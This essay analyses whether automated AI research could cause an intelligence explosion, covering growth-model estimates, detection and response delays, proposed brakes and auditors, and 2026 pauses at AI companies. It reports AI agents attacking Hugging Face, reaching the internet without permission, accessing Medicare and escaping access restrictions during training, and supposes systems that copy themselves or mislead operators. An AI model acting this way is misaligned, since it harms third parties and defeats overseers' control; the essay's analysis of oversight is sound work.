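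In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is above 1, software can grow explosively if the returns on research are high enough. When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

The estimate of σ is based on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give a σ of 2.58.

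Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though computing became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

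Neither estimate is reliable. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. In one of the paper's checks, which calculates the price of computing differently, the estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

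The estimate near zero has a worse problem, because it takes the ratio in which OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024 and applies it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The paper warns that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio varied a lot.

One reply to the objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If the results of a run one thousandth of full size carry over to the largest models, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Human researchers already work this way, so a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI systems kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs, the bottleneck would ease without new chips. The data can't show whether AI systems would improve in this way, because it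 ends in 2024 and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research in the years it covers.

In this model, a bottleneck could also rule out explosive growth but still allow a dangerous speed-up. Suppose σ is 0.5 but computing's weight in research is only 10 percent, not 50 percent. Unlimited labour then raises output tenfold, which is the speed-up Ord warned about. Ruling that out would require σ to be close to zero or computing to have a large weight.

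Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two kinds of progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing over more tasks. A software explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

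He estimated a returns parameter for each, which must be above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs.

Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence, not to represent anyone's beliefs, so he says the 49 percent figure isn't the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, so it doesn't address the objection that Whitfill and Wu examined. Including that computing would probably make explosions less common in the simulations. The capability estimate also depends on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI models, and the work inside an AI company may have a quite different mix of task lengths.

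His finding about what to measure is more useful. In his model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. AI companies are best placed to measure that rate in their own models.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI can already keep its own progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding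 agents appeared.

A 9 percent gain is still large, since ten more points would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the gain is rising, so the loop might sustain itself before long. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' own reports, which are weak evidence. Staff at Anthropic rated AI's help far above the speed-up that METR measured. If engineers elsewhere similarly overrate AI's help, the true gain is further below the threshold.

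The shortage of computing could also ease. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more money, which companies spend on more chips and data. This would be slower than a software loop, and it could run into limits on electricity or capital. But a chip shortage only postpones a company's experiments. Overall, the evidence is too weak to rely on such a shortage to keep progress slow.

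### How much can change before people react

If capability doubles every D days and people need d days to respond to a problem, capability grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(d/D).

The result depends only on how the delay compares with the doubling time:

| Delay | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| One month | 1.2 | 2 | 20 |
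| Three months | 1.7 | 8 | over 8,000 |

A four-month doubling time is at the fast end of recent experience. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Doubling that length doesn't mean a model is twice as dangerous, so the table is only a guide to how outdated people's knowledge would be by the time they acted on it. If growth accelerated during the delay, their knowledge would be even more outdated.

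Two incidents in 2026 suggest how long it currently takes a company to discover what its AI agents have done. From July 11 to 13, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents had reached the internet without permission. In August, OpenAI also learned that its agents had accessed Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, in June, between one and three months earlier.

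At a four-month doubling time, OpenAI's systems would have changed only modestly before the company found out about the Medicare access. If the doubling time had been one week, the systems responsible would have been many generations out of date by then, and investigators might have been studying a flaw that no longer existed or one that every later system had inherited.

These cases may also make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out the incidents with the longest delays, which are those nobody has noticed yet. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, but someone still has to find the serious ones.

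After detecting a problem, people have to decide what to do and then do it. Before capability grew by 10 percent, they would have about 17 days if it doubled every four months, or 23 hours if it doubled every week. A company might be able to respond within 23 hours in an emergency, but a legislature almost certainly couldn't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

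Automatic safeguards, such as the safety rods in Fermi's pile or Anthropic's monitor for its agents, can act much sooner. But they only help with problems they were designed to detect. OpenAI needed nine days in July partly because it first had to find out whose agents they were.

### Which slow steps would remain

Waiting for training runs and human approval may slow AI research much as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months: three for research, two for the training run, and one for testing and approval. If AI makes the research a hundred times as fast, the generation still takes a little over three months, so the whole cycle is only about twice as fast.

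That protection lasts only while every generation has to go through the slow steps. If AI systems could sustain their own improvement just by rewriting the software around a model, which involves no long training run, those steps would no longer limit the loop, and it would be like a reactor past prompt critical. Ord thinks such improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. This seems likely, but the argument would be weaker if the model could be changed quickly and with little compute.

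The slow steps can also become shorter. Physics fixes the share of neutrons that come late, whereas a company chooses how long its AI systems wait for people. In sessions with employees, Anthropic's agents spent around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Without those waits, the sessions could run up to five times as fast, which gives any company racing a competitor a reason to cut them. More efficient training methods would also shorten training runs, unless companies used the savings to train larger models. In the six-month example, halving the training run and dropping the month of testing and approval would shorten the generation to about one month.

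Chip supply has a different role, because a software improvement loop can repeat many times on the same chips. A shortage limits how many experiments and automated researchers can run at once, but it doesn't delay each generation until new chips are made. It is therefore more like a limit on the amount of uranium in the pile than a delay between fissions.

Human approval is both the easiest of these delays to keep, because people can decide to keep it, and the easiest to lose. A month-long approval period gives people little protection if they spend it signing off on summaries they can't check.

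### Speed limits, auditors and off switches

The most prominent proposals for deliberate brakes come from the September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others. Stan reported that more than 20 researchers wrote it in a personal capacity, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI's official summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper warns that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

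The authors don't treat an explosion as certain. According to Olson, they accept that limits on computing, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs might prevent many of their scenarios. Their case for brakes is that people have to build them beforehand, when nobody yet knows whether they will be needed. GovAI's summary recommends, among other things:

- a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities
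- monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the option to shut them down
- auditors who work inside AI companies
- AI research in secure, isolated environments
- international agreements to pace progress if necessary, with tools to verify them.

Ord suggested limiting how much capability can increase per month and enforcing pauses when AI reaches certain levels. One way to choose the limit is to use the delay formula. Suppose people take three months to discover a serious incident and want capability to grow by no more than half in that time. The doubling time must then be at least five months. If they can discover incidents in nine days, a doubling time of about fifteen days is enough. Better monitoring would allow faster progress at the same level of risk, which might make companies more willing to pay for monitoring.

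The main difficulty with limiting the speed of AI progress is measuring it. Capability has no agreed unit, and a company could make a model that scores poorly on the official test but is very good at AI research. Regulators could instead set a minimum time between generations, which would be easier to check because training runs have dates and use a lot of electricity. But that alone would still permit a huge jump in each generation. If regulators required three months between generations and allowed each to be at most twice as capable as the last, capability could rise no more than 16-fold in a year. The cap on each jump would still require measuring capability, but an error in one test would matter less than if regulators relied on the test alone.

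Shutdown options only help if someone notices a problem in time and the shutdown works. The shutdown button at Chernobyl shows why they should be tested well before an emergency. Sienicki and Sienicki list people's dependence on AI among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. If a hospital relied on an AI system to run its intensive care unit, switching the system off could kill patients. Shutting down a research experiment is usually much easier, because few people outside the company depend on it.

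Amodei made a related proposal in another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on September 12, 2026. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. This promise is easier to make than a promise to slow down, because neither company has to reduce its pace to keep it.

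Outside evaluators may also be slow. METR took eleven weeks to study Anthropic. In that time, capability would grow about 1.6-fold if it doubled every four months and about 2,000-fold if it doubled every week. Auditors at a company advancing very quickly would therefore need to see the research continuously and have someone they could alert immediately. They would also need the power to stop an experiment, or a regulator who had that power and could use it within a day.

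### What a mathematical guarantee would cover

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes brakes with accompanying proofs. Operators would track physical quantities such as power and data bandwidth, as well as benchmark scores. They would limit growth by capping power, slowing processing and requiring a system to pass tests before it continues.

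Their main results concern singular growth. If capability I always grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)),

where I₀ is its starting level. With I₀ = 1, a = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, this happens within four years. Conversely, they use the same integral test as Ord to find limits on the growth rate that would rule this out.

The mathematics is standard, but the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The controls are described in the paper's highlights as keeping growth "within safe bounds", but the central theorem only rules out capability becoming infinite in a finite time. Exponential growth meets that condition at any speed. A system whose capability doubled every hour would improve almost 17-million-fold in a day and still count as stable.

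Jafari and colleagues also leave out much of what an operator would need. They omit the detailed design of the controls and the full robustness results "for brevity", and they leave delayed feedback to future work. Delays are central to the problem because a controller that acts on old measurements can respond too late, even if it would work well with current ones.

Their statistical tests are another weak point. A company meets one part of the proposed safety certificate if its data fail to show that p is above 1. Noisy data are more likely to fail to show this, so a company with poor measurements could pass this part more easily than one with good measurements. The certificate also requires an upper limit on growth at all higher levels of capability, which Ord showed nobody can work out from measurements at present levels without strong assumptions.

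The physical limits in the paper also leave a lot of room for growth in computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Present chips are far less efficient. A legal cap on electricity could restrict computing far more than this physical limit does, but it wouldn't stop software from doing more with each watt.

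The idea of building controls around quantities that inspectors can measure is still a good one. The guarantee would be much more useful if it set a minimum doubling time D, so that

dI/dt ≤ (ln 2 / D) I.

This speed limit excludes growth that is too fast for people to respond to, as well as growth that becomes infinite. D can come from measured delays, but operators would still have to show that their power caps and tests keep I below the limit.

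### Pauses in 2026, and the pressure against them

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. According to its September post "Path to Astra", it also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until August 28. Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

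OpenAI went further in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past restrictions on internet access during a training run on September 20. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

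These pauses are good evidence that people could still stop training in 2026, even at companies with a lot of money at stake, but weaker evidence that people could stop an intelligence explosion. The companies acted after something had gone wrong, and their systems depended on data centres the companies controlled. A system that had copied itself elsewhere, or had persuaded its operators that nothing was wrong, would be much harder to stop.

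A company that pauses also falls further behind when progress is faster. During a two-week pause, a rival that continues would improve by about 8 percent if capabilities double every four months, but fourfold if they double every week. The pressure to continue would therefore be greatest when progress was fastest, which is also when a pause would be most needed.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It had already dropped this promise under similar pressure in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, because a pause by one careful company might only let a less careful one get ahead. But if every company reasons this way, none would pause in a close race, because none would have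 a clear lead. Anthropic still chose to pause partially in August, but it is no longer bound to pause when competitors are close, which is when a pause would weaken its competitive position most.

A government could remove this problem by making every company slow down together. President Trump refused, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Even if one country did slow down, companies elsewhere would be free to continue, so Chan and colleagues want agreements that let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

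Such an agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors could probably detect a secret expansion of computing power by counting chips and measuring the electricity that data centres use. A software explosion would be much harder to detect, because it could happen on chips they had already counted. Detecting it would require knowing what those chips were doing, which would probably take inspectors inside the companies or equipment that could report on the work without revealing trade secrets.
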